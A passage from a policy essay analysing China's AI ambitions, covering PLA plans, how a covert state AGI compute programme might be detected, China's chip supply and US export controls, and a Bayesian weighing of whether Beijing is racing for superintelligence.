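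Revenue helps American developers pay for larger models, but so far it has helped Chinese developers less. Zhu says that few uses of AI earn a steady profit and that income does not cover the rising cost of training and running models. Serving customers also takes chips that researchers need, as Lin Junyang said of Alibaba.

Wide deployment may give engineers useful experience, but the benefit is hard to measure. Engineers who serve millions of users learn to get more from each chip and discover where their models fail. However, DeepSeek built V3 and R1 before it had a mass audience, so a company can get close to the frontier without one.

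### What the military wants

The People's Liberation Army (PLA) has its own plans for what it calls "intelligentised" warfare (智能化战争), in which AI helps forces find targets, make decisions and coordinate machines faster than the enemy. *China's new five-year plan reinforces PLA shift to 'intelligentised' warfare* (Nishanth P) reports that the 15th Five-Year Plan prioritises this shift and emphasises AI, unmanned and autonomous systems, networked information infrastructure and emerging technologies.

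None of this requires AGI. Drones can recognise ships and swarms can keep formation without matching people at nearly all cognitive work. Some of the software can come from ordinary companies. Reuters reported in October 2025 that Chinese military tenders had mentioned DeepSeek, whose models anyone can download. AGI would be useful to the PLA, and believers in the dominance doctrine would expect it to decide a war. But an army that wanted only better drones and faster staff work would ask for much the same things.

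### What could China hide?

Published plans would not reveal a secret programme. Geopolitechs observes that Chinese officials say much less about AGI than Americans do, and that some foreigners therefore imagine a hidden Manhattan Project. The most specific suggestion of a secret programme comes from Joe Webster of the Atlantic Council, in *Beijing Military City may be top cover for a covert AGI program*. The complex of that name covers about 1,500 acres in the southwest of the capital, roughly ten times the area of the Pentagon, and shows signs of underground construction. Webster argues that it has the space and security for an enormous data centre, and a cover story that would explain both. He acknowledges that there is no public evidence of large-scale AI computing there.

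People and ideas are the easiest things to hide. An algorithm fits on a memory stick, and a few hundred researchers could move to a closed institute. Their absence might still reveal the project. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American papers on nuclear fission had stopped appearing and warned Stalin. But a secret Chinese team could reduce that risk by building on methods that others publish and leaving the best-known researchers in their current jobs.

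Hardware is harder to conceal because chips use a lot of electricity and nearly all of it turns into heat. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares what an observer could see at sites of different sizes. The power figure for the largest site comes from *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025).

| H100 chips or equivalent | Power | What is visible from outside |
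|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Fits in a 12-metre container with ordinary cooling units |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Cooling equipment like that of a hospital or hotel |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large chillers, which are unusual on such a small building |
| 100,000 | About 130 MW | Cooling on a much larger scale and the power supply of a big industrial plant |

One program for spotting data centres in satellite images found every site above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed every smaller one. Those results apply only if nobody is trying to hide the sites. Koopmanschap and Barten think nobody can rule out a deliberately hidden site with between 10,000 and 100,000 H100-equivalents, although hiding one at the upper end would be difficult.

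Parshall (2026), in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, calculates that a site in that range, with about 20,000 H100s drawing 32 megawatts, could complete a training run of 10<sup>27</sup> calculations in two years. That is roughly 50 times the usual estimate for training GPT-4. The building would need at least 5,000 square metres, less than a football pitch. But better chips and methods soon make such a slow run obsolete. To finish in six months, the site would need four times as many chips and nearly 130 megawatts.

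The state could also spread the chips across many sites. Parshall shows that data from the electricity grid could reveal even 16 H100s running on their own meter, since they use as much power as about 20 American households and never switch off. But the method requires access to the grid's records, which Beijing would be very unlikely to give foreign analysts without a treaty. Chips behind a large factory's meter would be harder to find. A military site could generate its own electricity, and Scher and Thiergart note that some naval reactors are big enough to power 100,000 H100s. But *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker et al., 2025) points out that a very dispersed network would probably involve many accomplices, any of whom might reveal it. Suppliers of specialised equipment could also expose it.

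China has failed to hide large construction projects before. Commercial satellites revealed its new missile silos (Good Authority, *Commercial satellites, not U.S. intelligence, revealed China's missile program*). Its data centres are also visible. By May 2025, analysts had counted more than 250 for AI, built or announced (Erwin, 2025, *New report details China's push to dominate artificial intelligence*).

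The best place to hide a training project may therefore be a data centre that everyone knows about. Satellite images can show that a state telecom firm has built one, but not whose model is being trained there. Epoch AI, which maps data centres in the United States, says that even a perfect analysis of a site may leave it "in the dark about who uses it", according to 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*. If it is that hard to tell which American company is using a site, it must be at least as hard to tell whether the PLA is using one.

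The lack of evidence is a stronger reason to doubt a large secret programme than a small one. Epoch AI attributes 1.12 million advanced AI chips to China without tracing them to particular companies. A secret cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents would take about a tenth of them, or more if many are weaker than an H100. Chinese companies would probably notice losing that many. They do complain of shortages, but export controls can explain those. We can infer almost nothing from the lack of evidence about a project of a few thousand chips. Such a project could exist, and might succeed if it found a much better method, but it would be too small to count as an all-in race.

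## How much computing power does China have, and what do export controls change?

In early 2026 China had access to computing power equal to about 2.8 million Nvidia H100 chips, more than an eighth of the world's total, according to ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*. Just over half came from smuggled chips or chips that Chinese companies rented abroad. American export controls explain much of this mix, and since November 2026 they have also covered renting.

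### The controls since 2022

In October 2022 the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) restricted sales to China of advanced AI chips, some chipmaking tools and parts for supercomputers. The chip limit depended on both a chip's arithmetic speed and how fast it could exchange data with other chips. Nvidia could no longer sell its A100 in China, so it designed the A800 and H800 for that market. These were about as fast at arithmetic but had slower links to other chips. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese customers bought roughly 121,000 A800s and 116,000 H800s in a year. DeepSeek trained V3 and R1 on H800s.

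BIS banned both chips in October 2023 by setting a much stricter limit on arithmetic power. A companion rule restricted more types of chipmaking equipment and extended the licence requirements to 21 more countries under American arms embargoes, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More products and countries added to export restrictions on advanced chips*. Nvidia's next model for China, the H20, had about 15 per cent of the arithmetic power of its H200 but high memory bandwidth, so it could read stored data quickly. China bought about 1.5 million H20s.

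American policy changed direction several times in 2025. In April Washington began requiring a licence to sell Nvidia's H20 chip to China, which stopped sales, and in July it lifted the restriction. On 8 December President Trump announced that Nvidia could ship the far more powerful H200 to "approved customers" in China (ArentFox Schiff, *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*).

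The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) changed how officials handle applications to export the H200 and similar chips to China from 15 January. Officials had refused these licences by default, and they now judge each application separately. Introl's *BIS Export Policy Shift* lists a 25 per cent tariff and a 50 per cent cap on volume among the conditions. An independent laboratory must test every shipment before it leaves the United States, and the applicant must list remote users from China and several other countries. The Institute for Progress's *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026) estimated that the rule could allow exports of up to one million chips.

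The latest rule took effect on 19 November 2026. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains its main parts:

- Anyone supplying advanced chips to a data centre, anywhere in the world, needs a licence if they know it will provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters in China.
- Data centres that already do so have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions".
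- Exporters need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, unless the recipient is a qualifying company with an American parent.
- Chip factories have fewer ways to show that a chip they make for a Chinese designer is not an AI chip.

"Significant" means more than 12 million points of "total processing performance", a measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it works with. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold is about 760 H100s. Those chips would take five months to repeat the final training run of DeepSeek's V3. A company could still do useful research below the threshold, but it could not train a frontier model in a reasonable time. BIS adds together data centres that are networked to work as one, so an operator can't avoid the rule just by splitting a cluster between two buildings.

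The January policy on H200s is not among the changes in the new rule, so it probably remains formally in force. But Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said on 17 November that the company had stopped shipping such chips to China (AsiaOne, *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China*, 2026). BIS confirmed in May that the foreign branches of Chinese companies also need licences, after some companies had found the older rule unclear (Crowell & Moring, *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements*, 2026).

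Congress may tighten the controls. The House of Representatives has voted 369 to 22 for the Remote Access Security Act, which is meant to close the rental loophole, Introl reports. In early December Congress was also considering stricter chip controls in the annual defence bill, according to The Washington Sun's *Lawmakers Look for Trump's Approval to Move on Stricter AI Chip Export Controls* (2026). After the reversals of 2025, a law might mainly make the controls harder for a president to relax.

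### Counting the chips

Researchers compare different chips by converting them into H100-equivalents. They divide the number of 8-bit operations a chip can perform each second by the figure for an H100, then multiply by the number of chips, as Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* explains. The measure ignores memory, software and the links between chips.

| Source of computing power | H100-equivalents, ChinaTalk's central estimate | Range |
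|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500 to 1,345,000 |
| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1,100,000 |
| Chips rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1,800,000 |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8 to 4.8 million |

The figure for legal imports is the most certain because Nvidia and AMD publish their sales. The figure for Chinese-made chips also draws on company reports. Huawei accounts for more than three-quarters of it, and Alibaba, Baidu, Cambricon, Hygon and several smaller designers account for the rest.

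Smuggling is much harder to measure. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates it in two ways. The first method starts from indictments and press investigations, which allege that nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents were diverted or went missing by the end of 2025. In the largest case, American prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion of Nvidia hardware. The first method then adjusts for false allegations and undetected smuggling, assuming that investigators have found about a quarter of the total. The second method multiplies the number of black-market sellers in China by the amount each probably sells. Combining the two gives an estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents, with a range from 290,000 to 1.6 million.

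Trade records also point to smuggling. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. None of these methods can show how many of the smuggled chips work together in large clusters. Nvidia does not service such clusters, and according to ChinaTalk, it is unclear how well other engineers can repair them.

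The estimate for rented chips is the least certain. It depends heavily on a few big sites in Southeast Asia, especially a cluster that ByteDance uses in Johor, Malaysia. ChinaTalk asked the four largest American cloud companies how much of their computing power serves Chinese firms, and none gave a figure.

Two other calculations make the total more believable. A second ChinaTalk writer estimated the computing power that China's models would need for training and use, and independently reached almost the same number. A reader of the article also pointed to a Chinese government speech that put the country's AI computing power at 1,590,000 petaflops at the end of 2025. An H100 performs about one petaflop in the 16-bit arithmetic often used for such figures, so this would be about 1.6 million H100s, close to ChinaTalk's estimate of 1.8 million for chips inside China. The similarity may be partly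 luck, since Chinese officials may count at a different precision and are unlikely to have a good record of smuggled chips.

### China's share of the world's computing power

Published figures for China's share range from 5 to 14 per cent because they count different things.

- *Chips that Chinese companies own.* Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts this at just over 5 per cent at the end of 2025, leaving out smuggled and rented chips. The share had fallen over time.
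- *Chips that end up in China.* Epoch AI used customs records and production data to arrive at the figure of about 10 per cent since 2022, against 72 per cent for the United States.
- *Chips that Chinese companies can use.* ChinaTalk's 2.8 million is 14 per cent of the 20 million H100-equivalents that Epoch AI estimates for the world.

Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute*. Google alone had the equivalent of about 5 million H100s, nearly twice what ChinaTalk estimates all of China could use.

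The gap in new chips is wider than the gap in existing ones. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, equivalent to 880,000 H100s, and Nvidia to ship 5.9 million, equivalent to 23 million H100s. Huawei's output would be less than 4 per cent of Nvidia's in computing power, and no more than 6 per cent even at the extremes of the estimate. China also gets chips from smaller Chinese designers and from smugglers, who brought in about 480,000 H100-equivalents in 2025 on Epoch AI's central estimate, but adding these would not narrow the gap much.

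### Why China cannot simply make more

An AI chip has two main parts, the logic that does the arithmetic and the memory that feeds it data. Chinese factories have trouble making both.

The most precise lithography machines come from the Netherlands, and export controls keep them out of China. China's leading chipmaker, SMIC, therefore uses older machines and fits about 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, half the density of the chips that Taiwan's TSMC makes for Nvidia. Older methods also produce more faulty chips. If defects are spread evenly over a silicon wafer, the share of working chips falls exponentially as chip area increases. With one defect per five square centimetres, for example, about 26 per cent of chips measuring 665 square millimetres would work, compared with 45 per cent of those measuring 400. Epoch AI notes that Huawei made almost exactly this reduction in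 size between the Ascend 910C and the Ascend 950, probably to get more usable chips from each wafer.

Even so, logic is probably not the main limit currently. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* calculates that SMIC could make tens of millions of Ascend logic dies a year if it used all its advanced capacity for them. Each die is a bare piece of silicon that still needs memory before anyone can use it.

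The best AI chips use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is made of stacks of thin memory dies wired closely to the processor. South Korean companies make much of the world's supply, and American controls restrict the sale of HBM to China. Huawei has been using a stockpile, which Epoch AI expects to run out in 2026. The Chinese memory makers CXMT and XMC can supply enough for about 240,000 of Huawei's best chips this year. Half of Huawei's output for 2026 therefore uses slower memory, closer to the kind in phones and laptops.

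If Huawei had to rely only on Chinese high-bandwidth memory (HBM), its output of computing power could stay at around 1 per cent of Nvidia's through 2028. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much HBM as China made for it in 2028, it would produce only about 11 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia.

Software is another problem. Nvidia's programming tools, CUDA, have been in use for nearly twenty years, while Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes the Chinese alternatives as "bug-prone, poorly-documented, and unstable". For example, Chinese authorities pushed DeepSeek to train the successor to R1 on Huawei chips, according to the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, but the company reportedly ran into unstable performance, slow links between chips and gaps in Huawei's software.

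Huawei partly makes up for its weaker chips by connecting more of them. Its CloudMatrix system links 384 chips, compared with 72 in one of Nvidia's racks. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates that Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has the computing power of 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips, or about 7 per cent of that of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

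### Training, experiments and users

A shortage of chips affects a company's work in different ways, depending on what it needs the chips for.

The size of the biggest cluster matters most for training a frontier model. Parshall's example training run of 10<sup>27</sup> calculations would take Horinger about six months if its chips worked as well as H100s. Colossus 2 could finish it in about two weeks. A Chinese company can still carry out the run, but its American rival could try several variations in that time.

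Experiments are easier to fit onto scattered chips, since many are small. But a laboratory needs hundreds of them to find out which ideas are worth a full training run, and when chips are short, it can postpone experiments more easily than it can turn away paying customers. Lin Junyang's complaint that Alibaba used most of its computing power to serve customers suggests that research suffers first. Outsiders can't easily tell how much research is lost, because they can't count the experiments a company didn't run.

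Serving users takes more chips as a model becomes more popular. Moonshot paused new subscriptions when its servers neared capacity, according to Creative Strategies' *China's AI Arms Race Runs Through Its Chips*. But weaker chips do best at serving. A model repeatedly reads its parameters from memory as it writes an answer, so memory bandwidth often matters more than arithmetic. The H20 is arguably better at this than the H100, although it counts as only 15 per cent of an H100. By Epoch AI's figures, Nvidia's B300 provides more than three times as much arithmetic per dollar as Huawei's Ascend 950DT, but about the same memory bandwidth per dollar. H100-equivalents therefore understate how many users China can serve. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* reports that Chinese chips already run popular models for users and are beginning to train them.

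Chinese developers also reduce the number of chips they need. One method, called mixture of experts, divides a model into many parts and uses only a few of them for each word. DeepSeek's V3 uses about 37 billion of its parameters at a time, or less than 6 per cent. Other methods store numbers with fewer digits or compress a finished model. In November 2026 Zhipu released GLM-5.4, a model with 750 billion parameters that the company says can match models three or four times as large.

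Export controls may have encouraged this work. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues, 2026) found that after October 2022 Chinese researchers shifted their attention towards compressing models, adapting them with less computing power, and running them on small devices. These methods reduce the effects of a chip shortage but don't end it. Chinese laboratories publish many of them, so American companies can use the same methods on far more chips.

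### Losing access to chips abroad

Renting has been the easiest way for Chinese companies to use Nvidia's newest chips. Distance seems unlikely to stop them from using chips abroad for large training runs, because a company can move the whole run to the foreign data centre. A reader made this point in reply to ChinaTalk, which doubts that such runs are feasible, citing the delay in sending data to and from China. If the reader is right, Chinese rules on sending users' data abroad may be more of an obstacle than the delay.

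Moonshot's reaction to the November rule supports this. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports that the company usually takes about six months between major releases and expects this to stretch to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing power. The article's sources are anonymous, and the forecast applies to a complete loss of access, whereas the rule allows small amounts without a licence and more with one. Still, a company that used foreign chips only to answer customers' questions would have no obvious reason to expect such a delay. Radar Digital's *TSMC and Samsung restrict chips to China; Moonshot cancels US$ 150 million* (2026) reports that Moonshot has already given up a contract for new Nvidia chips in Indonesia.

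Zhipu had planned to release GLM-5.5, a model with about 3 trillion parameters, in November. One of the newspaper's sources attributed the delay partly to better American defences against distillation, and said the new rule could push the release into 2027. The two problems make each other worse, because a company that can distil less needs more computing power.

Nvidia had begun to tighten access before the rule came out. It told foreign cloud companies to earn at least 51 per cent of their revenue outside China, according to *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits* (Udinmwen, 2026). Asian data centres have since been looking for American customers to replace Chinese ones, according to The Business Times, and the price of renting a B300 has fallen 7 per cent since the end of October. If Chinese customers leave these sites, American developers may take their place.

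### Beijing's own restrictions

The Chinese government also keeps American chips out. Nvidia sold no H20s in China in the quarter that ended in July 2025 because the US government had stopped the sales, according to Geopolitechs' *Huawei Executive*. The US government relented that month, but on 31 July the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, summoned Nvidia to explain alleged "backdoors" in the H20 that might let outsiders track or disable it. Nvidia denied that there were any.

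The restrictions then spread to other chips. In September 2025 the Financial Times reported that the regulator had told large technology companies to stop testing and ordering the RTX Pro 6000D, another Nvidia chip for the Chinese market. In November Reuters reported that data centres with state funding had to use Chinese AI chips, and that those less than 30 per cent complete had to remove any foreign chips they had installed.

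H200s met similar obstacles. The first ones reached China only in August 2026, when Beijing licensed imports for ByteDance and Tencent case by case, according to *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026). Each company reportedly had American permission to buy up to 100,000, but Beijing required most of them to stay outside the mainland. By early November, hundreds of thousands of H200s sat unused in Hong Kong pending permission to cross the border, according to *Парадоксы мировой чиповой войны. Сотни тысяч дефицитных GPU Nvidia зависли в Гонконге* (CNews, 2026).

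An H200 does arithmetic at the same speed as an H100, so 200,000 of them would provide almost a quarter as much computing power as Huawei's output for 2026. At least part of China's chip shortage in 2026 was therefore Beijing's own choice. Nvidia stopped shipping in November, so Chinese companies can no longer count on more H200s even if Beijing changes its mind.

### Do the controls slow China or make it self-reliant?

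Critics say the export controls have created the market that Chinese chipmakers needed. Before 2022 Alibaba or Tencent had little reason to buy a weaker Chinese chip with worse software. Huawei has since overtaken Nvidia as the main source of new AI computing power in China, at least on paper, and its output nearly doubled between 2025 and 2026. Liang and Li, in *China's AI chip swarm hits mass scale*, count more than a dozen Chinese brands of AI chip for data centres and conclude that the controls are speeding up the shift to Chinese chips. Meituan, a delivery company, says it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 Chinese accelerators, a claim that Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* examines. In August 2025 a Huawei executive said Chinese chip firms had largely overcome the American restrictions.

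Nvidia's long-time chief executive, Jensen Huang, made a similar argument from the American side. Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) quotes him as saying that giving up the Chinese market was "a disservice to our country". Both Huawei and Nvidia had a commercial interest in the argument, but the sales figures do not rely on their claims.

Jin and colleagues add that controls may have pushed Chinese developers towards open models. Around major American policy announcements, developers in China made more copies of open language-model projects to work on. The average rose by 0.143 copies per project per week, compared with 0.012 for American developers. This is a correlation, and other events in the same weeks, such as the release of new models, could also explain it. China's government had also favoured open-source software long before the controls.

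Supporters of export controls reply that Chinese firms would have received help anyway. The Institute for Progress argues that Beijing can create demand for Huawei by keeping American chips out of important infrastructure, so selling more Nvidia chips to China would do little to hold Huawei back. Beijing's treatment of the H20 and H200 fits this argument. The institute also argues that Chinese companies can't meet existing demand because controls on chipmaking tools limit their production, which fits Huawei's shortage of memory.

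The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* calculates that selling China three million H200s in 2026 would have given it more computing power than it could make itself until 2028 or 2029, which is consistent with Epoch AI's figures. The article also says that Huawei could increase production a hundredfold by 2027 and still make less than half as much as Nvidia. That looks like an exaggeration, because a hundred times Huawei's 2026 output would be 88 million H100-equivalents, almost four times what Nvidia is expected to ship this year.

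Critics and supporters of export controls are partly measuring different things. China now makes a larger share of the chips it uses, which is what critics mean by self-reliance, but its share of the world's computing power has fallen, as supporters want. Both trends can continue for years, because controls on chips give Chinese companies a reason to buy from Huawei, while controls on chipmaking tools and memory limit how much Huawei can sell them. Huawei is also less independent than its recent growth suggests, since many of its 2025 chips contained logic from TSMC and memory from South Korea.

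The evidence so far suggests that export controls are slowing China down. On 30 November 2026 Gavekal Technologies' *Chips*, a research service on Chinese industry, reported that Chinese developers were growing more pessimistic and saw themselves falling farther behind American laboratories. Whether the controls still slow China in the 2030s will depend mostly on its supply of high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Epoch AI expects Nvidia to have 11 times as much usable HBM as Huawei in 2028, down from 73 times in 2026, as Chinese factories expand. By then, the weakness of each Chinese chip will be a bigger problem than memory. Huawei plans to address it by stacking layers of logic, but this will not reach its AI chips until 2030.

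## Does the policy show what China wants or what it can afford?

Export controls make China's AI policy harder to interpret. A government that cares mostly about factories and hospitals would spread its money over thousands of applications, but so might one that wants superintelligence and can't get enough chips for a giant training cluster. Brookings describes China's approach as "partly driven by necessity" and partly by policy. That is probably right, but it leaves open what Beijing would do if it had all the chips it wanted.

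### Three hypotheses

The application-first hypothesis is that China's leaders would prefer applications even if they had unlimited chips. VandeHei takes this view, calling China "obsessed with state control and adoption". *Hedged Bets on the U.S.-China AI Race*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, gives the economic reasoning, which is that models built for particular commercial needs should pay off sooner than frontier models and that narrower investments carry less risk of a bubble. American Affairs' *National Orchestration and Provincial Competition* warns Americans not to assume that China is settling for second best, since its leaders may have made a "sincere and potentially well-founded judgment" about where AI's benefits will end up.

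The constrained-racer hypothesis is that China's leaders want to reach superintelligence first and lack only the means. The believer in ChinaTalk's staged debate explains China's lack of giant clusters this way: "If they had the chips, they'd build the clusters."

The hedger hypothesis is that China's leaders don't know whether superintelligence is close or would be decisive, so they back applications now and spend to keep the ability to race later. American Affairs also comes close to this view, saying that the central government has not yet settled on a single approach. Choyleva (2026) argues in *China is betting on spreading AI* that China can pursue frontier AI and deploy it widely at the same time.

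### Why dispersed spending proves little by itself

Under Bayes' rule, how far evidence should change a belief depends on how likely the evidence would be if the belief were true, compared with if it were false.

Suppose someone starts out thinking there is a 20 per cent chance that China is in an all-in race. They then learn that its AI spending is widely dispersed. They think a racing government that was short of chips would look like this half the time (a probability of 0.5), and any other government would look like this nine times out of ten (0.9). The new probability of a race is:

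(0.5 × 0.2) ÷ (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.8) = 0.10 ÷ 0.82 ≈ 12 per cent

All these numbers are invented, but they show that the evidence is weak. A long study of city budgets would lower this person's estimate of the chance that China is racing from one in five to about one in eight. The table shows the result for other starting points and other assumptions about how a racer would behave, keeping the 0.9 for non-racers.

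| Chance of a race before seeing the evidence | If a racer would disperse its spending 10% of the time | 50% of the time | 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.6% | 3% | 4% |
| 20% | 3% | 12% | 18% |
| 50% | 10% | 36% | 47% |

Two analysts can agree on every fact about Chinese spending and still disagree about whether China is in a race, because they expect different behaviour from a country that is. For an analyst who thinks such a country would concentrate its resources whatever the obstacles, the 10 per cent column applies, and dispersal is strong evidence against a race. For one who thinks export controls would leave it little choice but to spread them out, the 80 per cent column applies, and dispersal is almost no evidence against a race.

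Applying the rule again for each city would also be a mistake, because the cities with voucher schemes are all responding to the same signals from Beijing and the same shortage of chips. Someone who treated fifty such cities as independent evidence would end up almost certain that there was no race, even though they would have learned little after the first few.

Dispersed spending is even less useful for telling an application-first government from a hedger, since both would spread their money. If we gave the application-first hypothesis a 50 per cent chance and the hedger 30, seeing dispersed spending would raise them to about 55 and 33, leaving their ratio unchanged. To separate all three hypotheses, we need evidence on which their predictions differ.

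| Evidence | Application-first | Constrained racer | Hedger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local spending before the 2022 controls | Applications | Much more work on general AI than after the controls | Mostly applications, with a few bets on general AI |
| Allocation of scarce chips | Chips go to whoever has customers | One or two laboratories get most of the best chips | Several laboratories get enough to stay close to the frontier |
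| Foreign chips that Washington allows | Limits, if imports would hurt Chinese chipmakers | As many as possible, as soon as possible | Some, for the companies that need them most |
| Money, power and construction | Spread across the economy | Concentrated on frontier models and chipmaking | Spread, but with a lot for things a later race would need |
| Behaviour when controls loosen | Little change | Training clusters grow quickly | Limited purchases, with conditions |

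### Before the controls

Local governments were already paying mostly for applications in 2018, more than four years before the controls. The argument for applications also predates the controls. American Affairs traces it to *AI Superpowers*, a popular 2018 book by the Taiwanese scientist and entrepreneur Kai-Fu Lee. Lee compared AI to electricity and argued that after a breakthrough, the advantage passes from a few elite researchers to an "army of tinkerers". He thought AGI was decades or centuries away, if it was possible at all.

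This is strong evidence against the idea that China always wanted AGI and turned to factories only when the chips ran out. It is much weaker evidence against the idea that the government became interested in superintelligence after ChatGPT, because hardly any government was spending as if AGI were near before late 2022. Local budgets are also an indirect guide to what Xi wants. CSIS says 80 per cent of the contest for Chinese industrial subsidies takes place at the local level, where officials have their own careers to think about.

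### Who gets the scarce chips

In ChinaTalk's debate, the sceptic replies to the believer that China lacked belief in AGI more than it lacked chips. The sceptic's evidence is that China added more than a million AI chips in 2024, in theory enough for several clusters of 100,000 chips each, but they went into many small clusters, a lot of them underused.

The number overstates China's computing power. Even if all of these chips had been Nvidia H20s, a million would have done only about as much arithmetic as 150,000 H100s. That would still have been enough for one cluster as large as those American companies were then building, but the government would have had to take the chips from the many companies and cities that had paid for them. A government in an all-in race would presumably have done so, while one that was merely keen on AGI might not have thought it worth the trouble.

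A better test came in July 2026, when Beijing began deciding which companies could import Nvidia's H200. *Game-changer?* (Feng, 2026) reports that officials told Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek they would be able to buy some, and that each company had to explain why a Chinese chip would not meet its needs. *中, 알리바바·딥시크에 엔비디아 H200 구매 허용 추진* (권, 2026) reports that companies could use the H200s only for training and had to run their finished models on Chinese chips.

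Beijing reserved the best chips it let in for building models, which is some evidence against the application-first hypothesis. But Chinese chips are relatively better at running models than at training them, so even a planner with no interest in AGI might have reserved the imported chips in the same way.

The quantities were small. Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026) says ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000 chips by mid-August. With 10,000 H200s, a company could repeat the final training run of DeepSeek's V3 in about 12 days, but at that pace a run of 10<sup>27</sup> calculations, which is closer to the current frontier, would take more than nine years. A racer would have given all 20,000 chips to one company and probably demanded many more. Giving several rivals enough to keep competing is what we would expect from a hedger.

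### Refusing foreign chips

Beijing's limits on Nvidia's H200 chips are the best evidence that it is not in a hurry. *China Weighs Reversing Its Own NVIDIA Ban* (Zafar, 2026) reports that the 200,000 chips under discussion in July were less than half of what Chinese companies had asked for. *China to let AI firms buy Nvidia H200s, Information says* (The Straits Times, 2026) adds that the final number might be lower still, and that a single data centre can use more than 400,000 of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips. The state held back some of the computing power that companies wanted, so export controls can't fully explain the shortage.

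According to the reports, officials worried that a flood of American chips would hurt China's own chip industry, and they had concerns about cybersecurity. A government that expected superintelligence within two or three years, and thought the winner would dominate the world, would probably import the chips anyway.

But a government could also refuse foreign chips because it was preparing for a long race. If its leaders expected the decisive period to come in the mid-2030s, they would want a chip industry that Washington could not cut off. To build one, they would have to ensure that Chinese companies bought domestic chips now, even if that left Chinese laboratories further behind for several years.

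One objection to this reading is that Huawei doesn't seem to need protection at the moment. Its output is limited by a shortage of high-bandwidth memory rather than of customers, so keeping Nvidia out does little to raise it this year. The reply is that Huawei's software is also poor, and will improve only if good engineers have to use it and report its problems. A guaranteed market also makes it safer to invest in new factories. These are reasonable arguments for protecting Huawei in a long race, but they apply equally well to ordinary industrial policy.

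Beijing's refusal is strong evidence about the timing of any race but weak evidence about China's ultimate aims, as Bayes' rule can show. Take the 12 per cent chance of a race from the first example and divide it equally between a short race and a long one. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a government in a short race would limit imports like this 10 per cent of the time, while a government in a long race, or in no race, would do it 50 per cent of the time. The chance of a short race then falls from about 6 per cent to 1 per cent, but the chance of a long race stays at about 6 per cent.

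### Spending what China has plenty of

Beijing's use of yuan, electricity and concrete should be better evidence of its preferences than its use of chips, because the United States can limit China's supply of chips but not of the other three.

China's spending ranges from water pipes to computing networks, as The Straits Times' *Six Networks* (2026) shows. In January 2025 the state-owned Bank of China announced 1 trillion yuan of support for AI over five years, through loans, shares, bonds, insurance and leasing. That is 200 billion yuan a year, more than a third of the benchmark based on the Manhattan Project. According to ChinaTalk, the money was meant for chips, data and algorithms, but also for robots, new materials, biomanufacturing and the "low-altitude economy" of drones and flying taxis.

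Building water pipes is compatible with the constrained-racer hypothesis. If frontier laboratories can't get more chips, they have little use for extra money, so spending it on pipes takes nothing away from the race. Cases where officials had to choose between rewarding work on models and rewarding applications are more useful evidence. Hangzhou pays a company 1 million yuan for making a model open source and 5 million yuan for a product used in manufacturing or heavy industry, according to American Affairs. Chip shortages don't explain that preference very well.

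Chipmaking is the largest exception to the dispersed pattern. The third round of the state's semiconductor fund is worth $47 billion, and a country racing under constraints would put its spare money there. Governments at several levels also use money and electricity to steer companies towards Chinese chips. In DigiChina's forum on the Five-Year Plan, Charles Sun of Yale notes that energy subsidies have reportedly halved the power bills of some data centres that use Chinese AI processors. The finance ministry has proposed treating Chinese products as 20 per cent cheaper when comparing bids for government contracts.

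But the state started its semiconductor funds in 2014, long before most politicians had heard of AGI, and China also needs chips for cars, phones and missiles. The 2 trillion yuan data-centre plan is ambiguous in the same way, since any of the three kinds of government might want its quota for Chinese technology.

Kendra Schaefer makes a similar point about the plan's push for efficient computing. She argues that high-end chipmaking is now an engineering problem and more state support can do little to speed up progress, but the state can directly reduce waste in data centres. She expects more efficient computing to serve China well whatever happens with the export controls.

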